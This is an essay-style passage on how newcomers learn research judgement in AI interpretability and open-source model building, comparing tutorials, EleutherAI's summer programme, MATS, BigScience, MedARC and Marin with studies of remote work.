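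EleutherAI researchers reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random numbers. This makes it harder to believe that a dictionary lists the model's true features. Bricken and colleagues had found matching features in two separately trained models, such as a pair for Arabic script whose activity had a correlation of 0.91, but they had chosen which features to study in detail partly for ease of analysis.

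At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the features were useful by using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. Because of this and similar work elsewhere, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh describe results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. Probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler methods, even in the difficult conditions where they might have helped most.

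In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

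A sparse autoencoder's results also depend heavily on its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, of a design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. The design recovered 98.4 per cent of the true features when it kept 20, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. Nobody knows the true features in real data, so the setting can't be checked this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues also compare two ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. Editing the model's activity directly scored 84.5, while editing autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

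In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the turn against sparse autoencoders an overcorrection. An autoencoder may find things nobody thought of, while a probe needs someone to decide what to look for, and the comparisons with probes do not measure this difference.

### Who noticed first?

The open group published some early warnings. In mid-2023, Cunningham and Riggs reported that most features in a dictionary of 2,048 had no match in a dictionary of 4,096, though many of them were never active. They suspected that more training might help, but found mixed evidence. That September, Cunningham and colleagues reported that replacing one layer's activity with their reconstruction raised a small model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. A few weeks later, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no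 good way to recognise a real feature.

Enthusiasm lasted through 2024 despite both warnings. The more damaging results came from several places within a few months in 2025, and are hard to credit to one side. EleutherAI found that the features were unstable, and DeepMind helped show that simpler methods worked better on a practical task. Nanda, who had released the open replication in 2023, co-wrote DeepMind's negative report and mentored Subhash and Josh through MATS.

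Researchers who shared an office took about as long to lose confidence as those on the open server. This is some evidence, though not strong, that an open server isn't an especially bad place to learn which results to believe, since the same people often took part in both. The lack of an agreed test probably slowed progress more than the setting did. The physicists who built the early gravitational-wave detectors had the same difficulty, even though they met constantly.

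## Teaching research judgement online: tutorials, mentored sprints and in-person programmes

The people who built the first sparse autoencoders learned to judge their results as they went. Newcomers to interpretability can now start from tutorials, join an online project with a mentor, or win a fellowship that pays for them to live in Berkeley or London. These options differ greatly in how much personal contact they involve, so comparing them offers some evidence about which parts of research skill need it.

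### Tutorials and exercises

Neel Nanda, who published the open replication of Anthropic's autoencoder work in 2023, also created TransformerLens, a free library for examining language models. A user can load a public model, record what each layer computes, and change any of those values while the model runs, which makes techniques such as activation patching easy to try. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The user records one layer's activity during the Paris prompt and inserts it at the same layer during the Rome prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that layer carried information about the landmark.

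Callum McDougall wrote tutorials for the library, with exercises and solutions. Nanda's earlier guide for beginners, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, is largely a commentary on them. McDougall's exercises are now part of ARENA, a course for people who want to become alignment engineers. In one chapter, learners build a copy of GPT-2 by filling in one function at a time and running a test on each. They then load OpenAI's published weights to see whether their copy works. Learners can therefore tell for themselves whether they have succeeded, as the builders of the TEA laser could.

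Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, recommends three stages:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics. Write a small transformer, then learn four techniques well enough to program them: activation patching, linear probes, using a sparse autoencoder, and finding the texts that most strongly activate a feature.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Change approach after two hours without learning anything, and spend at least an hour afterwards working out what went wrong.
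3. Move on to longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, drop the project unless it looks truly promising.

The exercises for beginners are quite specific. To make a model sound happier, for example, a learner collects 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, records the activity h at a middle layer for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average h (happy prompts) − average h (sad prompts)

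The learner adds c × v to that layer's activity while the model writes, tries several values of c, and has another model rate how happy the results seem. Nanda also advises leaving each prompt's first token out of the averages, because its activity is often abnormally large. A beginner who did not know this might get a useless result.

Nanda also suggests using a chatbot as a tutor. The learner explains a technique in their own words, pretends somebody else wrote the explanation so the chatbot won't flatter them, and asks what is wrong with it. A learner working alone can therefore get some of the questions and corrections that early EleutherAI members had to get from one another.

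### What Nanda says a guide cannot teach

Nanda calls experiment design a deep skill and admits, "I'm not sure how to teach it other than through experience." The best substitute he offers is studying experiments in good papers to work out what made them effective.

He is equally cautious about "research taste", the intuitions that help a researcher think of good ideas and predict which ones will work. He tells beginners to ignore it at first and instead extend a published paper or take a problem from a mentor. He explains that people learn fastest from quick feedback. A programmer knows within minutes whether a piece of code runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Beginners also tend to become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones. In *My Research Process*, Nanda warns that having too little scepticism doesn't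 feel unusual. If so, someone working alone may not notice the problem.

Nanda did write down some of the knowledge that Collins would call collective. His guide names several fashions that newcomers should avoid, including small improvements to sparse autoencoders. He often sees people working on ideas the field has abandoned, because they learned about them from papers and nobody told them that researchers had lost interest. His list solves this problem for a while, but he expected parts of the guide to date quickly, and joked that only one line needed no "as of early Sept 2025" disclaimer. Readers who can follow the list may not be able to update it when that happens.

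Nanda's remedy for slow feedback is a mentor. Someone who has seen many projects fail can warn a learner in the first week about a problem the learner might otherwise discover in the fourth month. When he began supervising, Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made, and he considers pressing people to abandon failing projects one of the most valuable things he does. He has an interest in promoting mentorship, since he mentors for MATS, a mainly in-person programme discussed below, and the guide invites readers to apply. But his argument doesn't depend on the mentor and learner meeting in person.

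### The Summer of Open AI Research

EleutherAI tried mentoring newcomers entirely online. Many people with no research experience were joining its server and offering to help, but EleutherAI had no good way to introduce them to the work. After a conversation in the off-topic channel, it organised the first Summer of Open AI Research in August 2025, at short notice and without a budget. Researchers from EleutherAI, the language model company Cohere, the AI safety group Apart and elsewhere proposed 12 projects. The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500.

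| Stage | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | More than 500 | |
| Accepted | 142 | Less than 28.4% of applicants |
| Active at the end | 99 | 69.7% of those accepted |
| Named on the four listed papers | 27, including mentors | At most 27% of those active at the end |

Two of the projects stopped after the first week. If they were of average size, together they had about 24 participants, which would account for more than half of the 43 people who left. Keeping 70 per cent of unpaid volunteers is good for an online programme, and EleutherAI expected to keep fewer the following year.

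At least four papers came out of the programme, on subjects including piano music and the spatial blind spots of models that process images. Most of the participants who worked on them had never published before. All four papers appeared at workshops, including one called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", and Nanda says workshops set a much lower bar than the main conferences.

EleutherAI also reports that people who finished were satisfied and that the experience helped some find jobs or win other fellowships. One participant, Eryawan P. Y., credited the mentors with teaching "when to ask the right questions", which is close to research judgement. These are self-reports from people who stayed to the end, and EleutherAI chose which ones to print. It had also selected participants it thought could contribute. Some would probably have published anyway, and EleutherAI did not track how many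 rejected applicants published.

For the second edition, EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) lists 16 projects and three workshop papers so far, but no figures for applications or dropouts. According to the project descriptions, mentors usually choose the question, method, reading and expected result before anyone joins. In one project, Gonçalo Paulo asks participants to train sparse autoencoders from several random starting points, measure how many features match, and investigate why two published studies disagree. This teaches participants to run a careful comparison, but Paulo had already noticed that the disagreement was worth investigating. An astronomy project is unusual in asking participants to direct the project and make research choices with a mentor's help.

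One of the 2026 papers grew out of work begun at SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs people with research mentors. The project moved to another online programme before it became a paper, though its leader came from SPAR.

### MATS and the remote programmes

SPAR can take a lot of people because it pays no stipends and lets them keep their jobs. It has accepted about 300 in a single round, roughly three times as many as MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). AI Safety Camp also runs part-time research projects online. MATS has taken a more expensive approach.

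MATS first combined remote training with in-person work. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, its 31 fellows spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda's group had a month of remote lessons that ended in a research sprint, and MATS used the results to help decide who would go on to Berkeley. The organisers evidently thought people could learn the basics at a distance, but the arrangement also made financial sense, since it is cheaper to test people before paying for their housing.

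MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes a 12-week programme in Berkeley and London for early 2027, with remote places only case by case. It differs from EleutherAI's programme in much more than location:

| | Summer of Open AI Research | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Hours a week | 6 to 30, depending on the project | 40 |
| Total hours | 30 to 150 | 480 |
| Applicants admitted | Less than 28% (2025) | About 5% (summer 2026) |

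MATS has better outcome data than EleutherAI. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment and 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme. Successful people are probably more likely to reply, but even if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, 36 per cent of everyone surveyed would be. More recently, MATS reported that about 80 per cent of all its former fellows were working in AI safety or security.

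These figures don't show that working in person is better. MATS fellows also have at least three times as many hours as participants in EleutherAI's programme, receive a stipend and are selected more strictly. Any of these differences could explain why they do well.

### What MATS gets for its money

MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week and covers travel, housing, office space, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. It encourages people to come in person because, it says, much of the programme's value lies in daily contact with other fellows and the wider AI safety community. Since MATS could run a remote programme for far less, this spending is good evidence that the organisers believe this. But working in person could be valuable even if it does little to teach judgement.

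Another benefit is the network. In the 2024 survey, 82 per cent said that their peers were a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, and 63 per cent had met a research collaborator. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow who was in Berkeley from January to March 2026 describes avoiding two dead ends after learning over dinner that other people were already pursuing two promising ideas. The fellow probably couldn't have found this out online, although it wasn't secret.

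This is relational tacit knowledge, and a message in a public channel could have conveyed it just as well. But people who fear being scooped have a reason not to post unfinished work publicly, though they may tell a friend about it at dinner. An office may therefore be useful both because people meet there and because it is private.

Contact also depends on somebody making the introduction. MATS acknowledges that some fellows began extending an earlier fellow's research before they knew that person, because nobody had introduced them. Similarly, nobody thought to ask Ben Wang about the accidental second layer norm in GPT-NeoX-20B.

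Motivation and free time matter too. The 2026 fellow estimated that most people worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, and sometimes 14. MATS had food delivered, found them housing, and dealt with problems ranging from leaks to empty printers. People with that much time will finish more research even without any teaching.

Nanda writes that a mentor's recommendation is also valuable in hiring, because employers find most references useless unless they know and trust the person giving them. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked former fellows how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was greater skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Contacts and credentials together received more than twice as many mentions as skill.

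Fellows do get help with judgement. The 2026 fellow's group presented its experiments to two mentors every Thursday, and the fellow sometimes learned that a full day's work had been "doomed from the start". But MATS promises only about an hour a week with a mentor, plus messages on Slack. A weekly hour is easy to hold remotely and doesn't require three months in a shared office, though Collins and colleagues would say that a video call is a poor imitation of meeting in person.

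MATS had a chance to compare in-person and remote work in 2024, when 36 fellows continued their projects for four months after the main programme. About 45 per cent worked from an office in London, 11 per cent from one in Berkeley and the rest remotely. Around three quarters of fellows published something, but MATS did not report the results by location. A comparison would have been unusually informative because all the fellows had passed the same selection and worked with mentors. The best group to study would be those who worked remotely because of visa problems, since they did not simply prefer to work alone. Even so, the comparison could not show whether people can learn judgement without ever meeting, because most of the remote fellows had probably just spent ten weeks with the others.

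### Carrying out research and judging it

Participants in remote programmes have clearly learned to use the tools, run experiments and write up the results. They have produced papers, a Python package and a website, which other people can inspect. There is much less evidence that they learned research judgement, mainly a few testimonials.

The evidence from MATS is only a little better. MATS tries to develop "taste" in its fellows, by which it means good judgement about which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test and how to measure progress. For summer 2026 it also tried to measure taste in applicants. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which about 394 of them evaluated an imaginary research direction. Running a similar exercise at the end of the programme, with a comparison group, would show whether fellows had improved.

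In an analysis of its selection data, MATS (2026) found that mentors who rated a fellow highly in one respect usually did so in every other. A single overall impression explained 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in their scores, so the ratings are of little use for measuring taste in particular.

The same analysis does suggest that programming ability does not separate strong fellows from weak ones. In three rounds, a coding test predicted admission but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may only mean that everyone admitted could already program well enough. But it fits fellows' reports in 2024 that they had more trouble with research methods and the finer details of machine learning than with basic programming.

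An experiment with AI systems separates the two abilities more clearly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has been given data unlike what it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to graphics chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

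The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the ones the original researchers had first tried, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 still left, and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

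An AI reviewer also gave both agents plenty of written criticism. It never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They had most of the relevant advice in writing but did not recognise which parts mattered, and people learning judgement from a guide face the same difficulty.

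The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had six days, while the original authors had spent months on their questions. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Its authors disagree about whether the failures came from poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to stick to early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

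Even so, the result shows that a system can carry out research well but judge it poorly. This may not be true of people, who can develop judgement over months of running experiments, as Nanda expects his readers to do. The agents had less than a week and often lost track of their own instructions.

The study also makes a beginner's published paper harder to interpret, because if an AI agent can do the engineering, the paper is weaker evidence that its author can do it. Nanda noticed in 2025 that his MATS fellows had become strikingly better within six months, and gave much of the credit to better language models. The fellow who went to Berkeley in 2026 had never used a graphics chip and relied on Claude to write code, but found its scientific reasoning unreliable. When asked to set up a blind review of a dataset, Claude often put the answer in the file name. The fellow tried supervising four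 experiments at once, found serious logical flaws in all of them, and settled on two at a time.

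## Comparison with semi-private collectives and with studies of remote teams

Several other groups have built models or datasets online since 2021, with different rules about who could watch the work. If newcomers learn mainly by watching experts, the more open groups should have taught more people.

| Group | Who can read the working discussion | How a newcomer starts |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Anyone who joins the server | Reads a project channel and offers to help |
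| BigScience (2021–22) | Invited participants, in the channels of groups they have joined | Joins one or more working groups |
| LAION | Anyone for some of it, selected members for the rest | In its chatbot project, writes or rates messages |
| MedARC | Anyone who joins the server | Watches a video call, then does a small test task |
| Marin | Anyone, on GitHub and Discord | Runs an experiment and records it publicly |

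### BigScience and its core team

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It ran for about a year and a half and produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022).

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (*BigScience*, 2022) could trace contributions to the project's releases from 365 of them, about 30 per cent. The project eventually had 30 working groups. Participants joined Hugging Face's company Slack as guests and saw only the channels of their own groups. People outside the project could not see the Slack, which Phang and colleagues considered a substantial difference from EleutherAI.

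Most participants were volunteers, and the project made decisions by consensus. Reaching consensus was slow, so Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to a problem when a deadline approached. It also supplied two programme managers, one full time and one part time. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without this help.

Fewer people did the engineering. Ecosyste.ms counts 15 people who changed the files in one of BigScience's repositories, and one of them, Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, made 680 of the 1,100 changes. The measure is crude because one person may save every small edit while another saves a month's work at once, and the project had other repositories. But it suggests that few of the 1,200 people in the project got much practice at running a large model.

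BigScience also had better access to experts than EleutherAI. Le Scao and colleagues list 28 people in the engineering group, including Mohammad Shoeybi and Jared Casper, who worked on Nvidia's Megatron, and Jeff Rasley and Samyam Rajbhandari, who worked on Microsoft's DeepSpeed. EleutherAI had built GPT-NeoX on the same two libraries, mostly by adapting the code, while BigScience could ask the people who wrote it. This probably helped BigScience train a model nearly nine times as large as GPT-NeoX-20B, though it also had more than four times as many chips. Even so, Le Scao and colleagues report that a software deadlock and a shortage of disk space each stopped the run for hours, and a full disk had also crashed GPT-NeoX-20B.

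Outsiders could follow the training itself. BigScience (2022) announced that the run had started on 11 March 2022 on 416 chips, and published the loss curves during the run. Its engineers also kept "chronicles" of what went wrong. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), a free guide to training models, lists these with similar logs from Meta and from the Chinese group that trained GLM-130B. BigScience kept its conversations private but published much of the know-how that came out of them. Readers of the chronicles can learn which fix worked, but they can't ask the engineers why they tried that one first.

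### Where text was not enough

BigScience tried to communicate mainly in writing so that people in every time zone could take part, but Akiki and colleagues found that live meetings were "instrumental in communicating more nuanced information". Participants drafting an ethical charter, for example, alternated between written comments and a call every two weeks because they had strong feelings about the definitions. They adopted the final version by questionnaire, which reached more people but left less room for discussion.

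At the end of the project, Akiki and colleagues surveyed the participants. Respondents rated communication within their working groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. People who had joined late had trouble navigating so many channels. Only 24 people answered, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with guests being able to see only their own groups' channels. EleutherAI had the opposite problem, in that its channels were few and crowded.

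MedARC, Tanishq Abraham's medical AI group, also relies on calls. It works in a public Discord server and is best known for MindEye, which reconstructs the image a person is viewing from a scan of their brain activity. Paul Scotti, who led that project, recommends a video call every week or two. He explains in *How to structure open science collaborations online* that Discord keeps information moving between calls, but that brainstorming and complicated discussions are easier in real time.

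Two groups that wanted to work in text therefore ended up holding regular calls. This counts against the idea that a chat channel can convey everything, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that people must work in the same room.

### Open servers that teach little

LAION, a non-profit best known for a dataset of nearly six billion captioned images, has a public Discord server. According to Phang and colleagues, LAION also made heavy use of private threads and had a second, private server, where it did a substantial part of its research before showing it to anyone. Their 2022 description may be a little unfair, because they were writing about LAION from outside and trying to show that EleutherAI was more open.

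LAION still found a way to use thousands of newcomers. In 2023 it organised OpenAssistant, in which more than 13,000 volunteers used a website to write or rate messages for a chatbot. CarperAI later used the resulting conversations to train StableVicuna. The dataset would have cost a company a lot of money to produce, but a person can write good answers for a chatbot without learning how to train one. The people who designed the project and cleaned the data will have learned much more.

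MedARC is more open than LAION, but Scotti advises project leaders to do very little teaching. Newcomers should first watch a group call in silence, then complete a small "gatekeeping" task, such as reproducing one analysis. Until then, leaders should refuse requests for a private introduction to the code. Leaders should explain the result they need without coaching people through each step, and keep the most important tasks for themselves or for people who have proved reliable. Scotti worries about spending time on people who later disappear, or mentoring keen beginners while the research stalls.

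These rules seem to have worked for research. MindEye and its successor appeared at two leading machine learning conferences. The first paper has 12 authors and the second has 11, but only three people, Scotti, Abraham and the neuroscientist Kenneth Norman, appear on both. Most of the volunteers were replaced within a year, and the project survived because its leaders stayed. This counts against the idea that an open community holds the know-how by itself. The newer volunteers could have learned the method by reading the code and the earlier paper, and by asking Scotti.

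Scotti isn't very worried about scooping, since a public code history shows who did the work first. But MedARC planned to keep some of its code private until someone asked for it, mainly to know who had looked. MedARC had more trouble with computing power. Stability AI had lent some to the MindEye volunteers, and when it stopped, they went back to their own machines and the collaboration "slowed dramatically". The volunteers hadn't forgotten anything, so this slowdown, like EleutherAI's lull in 2022, is little evidence about know-how.

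Access to a channel also does little for people who never speak in it. The forum post *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people* describes newcomers who decide that a project is too hard and leave, although they might have been able to help after a week. Others are too embarrassed to ask questions. The post recommends being able to reproduce a published paper before trying to lead one, and notes that some servers send beginners elsewhere to study.

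### Marin's public record of decisions

Marin has gone furthest in writing things down. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and Open Athena, a non-profit, now does most of the development. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper about another open project, describes Marin's aim as discovering and spreading the "process knowledge" needed to build advanced AI. In other words, Marin set out to publish what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge.

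Marin records every experiment, including its mistakes, as an issue, a public discussion page on GitHub. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links these pages to the training curves and often adds a one-sentence conclusion. One conclusion is that a penalty called z-loss can prevent a model's raw outputs from growing out of control late in training. An ordinary paper might mention that the model used z-loss, but a reader of the issue can see the problem that led Marin to use it.

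Marin also publishes a forecast of the final loss before it starts its largest training runs. This is unusually useful for people trying to learn judgement, because they can make their own guess, compare it with the experts' and later see who was right. Chat logs and papers are less useful for this because they mostly show what researchers thought after seeing a result.

In Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, the lead designer of Marin's newest model explains how the team looked for problems it had not thought of. One concerned the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. At the planned learning rate, the largest spike in their gradient was about six times the median, which looked harmless. The team then tried higher rates:

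| Learning rate for the embeddings | Largest spike, compared with the median |
|---|---|
| As planned | About 6 times |
| 1.2 times as high | About 60 times |
| 1.4 times as high | About 700 times |

The original setting was evidently close to a point where results get sharply worse, so the team changed how it trained the embeddings. Dial also recommends looking through many plots by hand, without searching for anything in particular. A beginner can follow this advice but may not recognise the one plot in fifty that matters.

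The same post explains a harder decision, when to start training. The team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and a deadline in December 2026. Every week it asked whether spending another week making the program faster would lead to a better model than starting immediately. It also avoided designs that differed much from its two previous models, which had trained without trouble, because that evidence would not have applied to a new design. The team finished pretraining, the main stage of training, on 5 November. The model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Training it on 18 trillion tokens took roughly eight times as much computation as training GPT-3.

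So at least some research judgement can be written down with effort, but it is less clear who has learned from it. Marin invites anyone to contribute, but the best evidence of learning concerns its staff. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes an earlier run that one person kept going on most days while much of the university was away for the summer. The run had sudden jumps in the loss, and Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, concludes that one full-time person was not enough. Making the work public had not produced many volunteers who could take over.

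By September 2026 Marin had ten full-time staff. Hall missed the preparations for the 535-billion-weight model because of a holiday followed by weeks of illness, and reports that the absence barely affected the project. A year earlier, Hall could not take a holiday without staying in touch. The know-how had clearly spread beyond one person, but to paid colleagues, some of whom may already have been experts. Hall credits Mark Muchane, who joined only weeks before the launch, with work on both the data and the training code. Muchane could read two years of public records, but could also ask nine colleagues.

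Marin's records also can't make up for tools and data that nobody has made public. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a smaller Marin model, is on GitHub and Discord. But open software for reinforcement learning is less mature than the tools in leading laboratories, and there is little good public data. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

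Openness is only loosely related to learning across these groups. It determines who can start. Mohammad Aflah Khan could join EleutherAI without an invitation but would have needed one for BigScience's Slack. After that, a newcomer's progress seems to depend more on whether an expert will answer questions and hand over a real task. BigScience put its participants in touch with the engineers who had written its tools, although it was closed to strangers, while MedARC admits anyone but limits access to its experts' time.

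### Feedback among software engineers

Economists and management researchers have measured some of these effects in companies. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, is the study most relevant to how beginners learn. It covers about a thousand software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between the two.

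Before the pandemic, engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22 per cent more written comments on their code than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings. Most of the difference disappeared when the offices closed, so it is unlikely that the teams in one building were simply more talkative. Having even one teammate in the other building reduced the feedback that engineers who still sat together gave each other, probably because the team moved its meetings online.

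Engineers who sat together exchanged more feedback but wrote less code, especially the senior engineers, who did much of the mentoring. Proximity reduced pay rises in the short run but increased them later, which suggests that the juniors had learned something valuable. Still, the main outcome measured was the number of comments, not skill, and the data come from one company that did not assign engineers to buildings at random.

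This study suggests that good written channels are not enough to solve the problem. The engineers made these comments in an online system that worked equally well from either building, yet people sitting a few blocks away wrote fewer of them. Sitting together seems to have made colleagues more willing to comment, or made it easier to follow up a comment with a conversation.

### New contacts at Microsoft

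In *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration among Information Workers* (2022), Longqi Yang, David Holtz and colleagues studied whom people talk to, using the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some employees had worked remotely before the pandemic, which let the researchers separate the effect of remote work from that of other changes that spring.

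When the whole company went remote, employees' networks became more static and more divided. The share of collaboration time they spent with people outside their usual cluster of colleagues fell by about a quarter. They also relied more on email and messages and spent less time in live conversation. Yang and colleagues expected this to make complex information harder to share, but did not measure what anyone learned. The study covers only a few months in which people were improvising, and the comparison can't remove every effect of the pandemic. For example, a parent with children at home may have behaved differently from one who had chosen to work remotely years before.

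### New ideas

For *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav ran an experiment in which 602 people, working in pairs, had five minutes to think of new uses for a product such as a frisbee. Half the pairs sat in the same room and half talked by video. The in-person pairs had 16.8 ideas on average and the video pairs had 14.7. Judges also rated more of the in-person pairs' ideas as creative. The researchers found a similar gap among 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company, whom they randomly assigned to work in person or by video.

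Video did no harm when the pairs had to choose their best idea. Brucks and Levav think the difference comes from where people look, and suggest that a narrower gaze goes with narrower thinking. The people on video stared at their partner's face and paid less attention to the room. If Brucks and Levav are right, the result may not apply to a text channel, where there is no face to look at. The tasks were also very short and needed no specialist knowledge, whereas an idea for a research project may take weeks to form.

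Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu tackled real research. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023) covers about 20 million scientific papers since 1960 and 4 million patents since 1976. They worked out how far apart each team's members were from the cities where they were based, then measured whether the work was disruptive. The usual score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

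where a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 30 papers cite only the new work, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, D is 0.2. A positive score suggests that the work replaced what came before, and a negative one that it built on it.

As the distance between members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the chance of a disruptive paper fell from about 28 to 22 per cent, and that of a disruptive patent from about 67 to 55 per cent. A possible reason is that, according to authors' statements about who did what, members of distant teams were more likely to share technical work, such as analysing data, and less likely to help conceive the research.

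The dataset is very large, but the measurements are indirect. Lin and colleagues did not observe how the teams communicated, and people in distant cities may have met several times. Teams also choose their members, and projects that need a distant specialist may differ from those that don't. Frey himself had reached a more optimistic result a year earlier, with Giorgio Presidente. *Disrupting Science* (2022) found that distance had once made breakthroughs less likely, but that remote teams did better from about 2010. The two studies use similar measures, so their disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

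Michael Gibbs, Friederike Mengel and Christoph Siemroth (2024) studied more than 48,000 employees at an Indian technology company. They reported that employees submitted as many ideas for improvements when they worked from home as they had in the office, but that the quality of the ideas fell. When the company later mixed home and office work, the number of ideas fell, particularly in teams whose members came in on different days. The pandemic complicates these comparisons as well.

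### How far the office studies apply

Most of these studies concern paid employees who already had an office, or teams whose members belonged to ordinary institutions. Microsoft's staff lost their corridor conversations in March 2020 and had no time to replace them. EleutherAI never had an office, and its members had used public channels from the start.

People also leave volunteer groups much more easily than jobs. An engineer who gets less feedback after an office closes remains in the data, while a newcomer who gets no answer on Discord probably leaves without anyone noticing. The people who remain are those who learn well from text or already know enough to get by. EleutherAI's success stories therefore show what is possible online, but we can learn more from the company studies about what happens to an average person.

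The finding about feedback fits the online groups fairly well. Scotti tells project leaders to limit mentoring, and EleutherAI now asks learners mainly to observe. A few experts among hundreds of strangers have to ration their attention. But Eric Hallahan went from reading the channels to helping lead GPT-NeoX, so some newcomers got enough attention. EleutherAI also avoided one problem that Emanuel and colleagues found, because it had no group of members who sat together and left the others out.

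The Microsoft result fits BigScience better than EleutherAI. Like Microsoft's employees, BigScience's participants communicated well within their groups and poorly between them. On EleutherAI's server, strangers such as Wes Brown made contacts that brought them into some of its main projects. But nobody has counted how many similar contacts failed to happen, and such contacts are much easier to make on a server full of people looking for collaborators than in a company whose staff already have teams.

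The results about new ideas are harder to apply. EleutherAI spent its first years trying to copy GPT-3, and a replication tends to get a low disruption score whether or not its authors worked together in person, because people who cite it usually cite the original too. VQGAN-CLIP is a better comparison, but it does not fit Brucks and Levav's frisbee experiment, in which each pair had only two people's ideas to work with. VQGAN-CLIP's users could see thousands of other people's attempts.

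The division of labour that Lin and colleagues describe appears in EleutherAI's summer programme, where mentors usually choose the question and participants run the experiments. But distance may not be the main cause, since mentors in mainly in-person programmes such as MATS also often choose a beginner's first problem.
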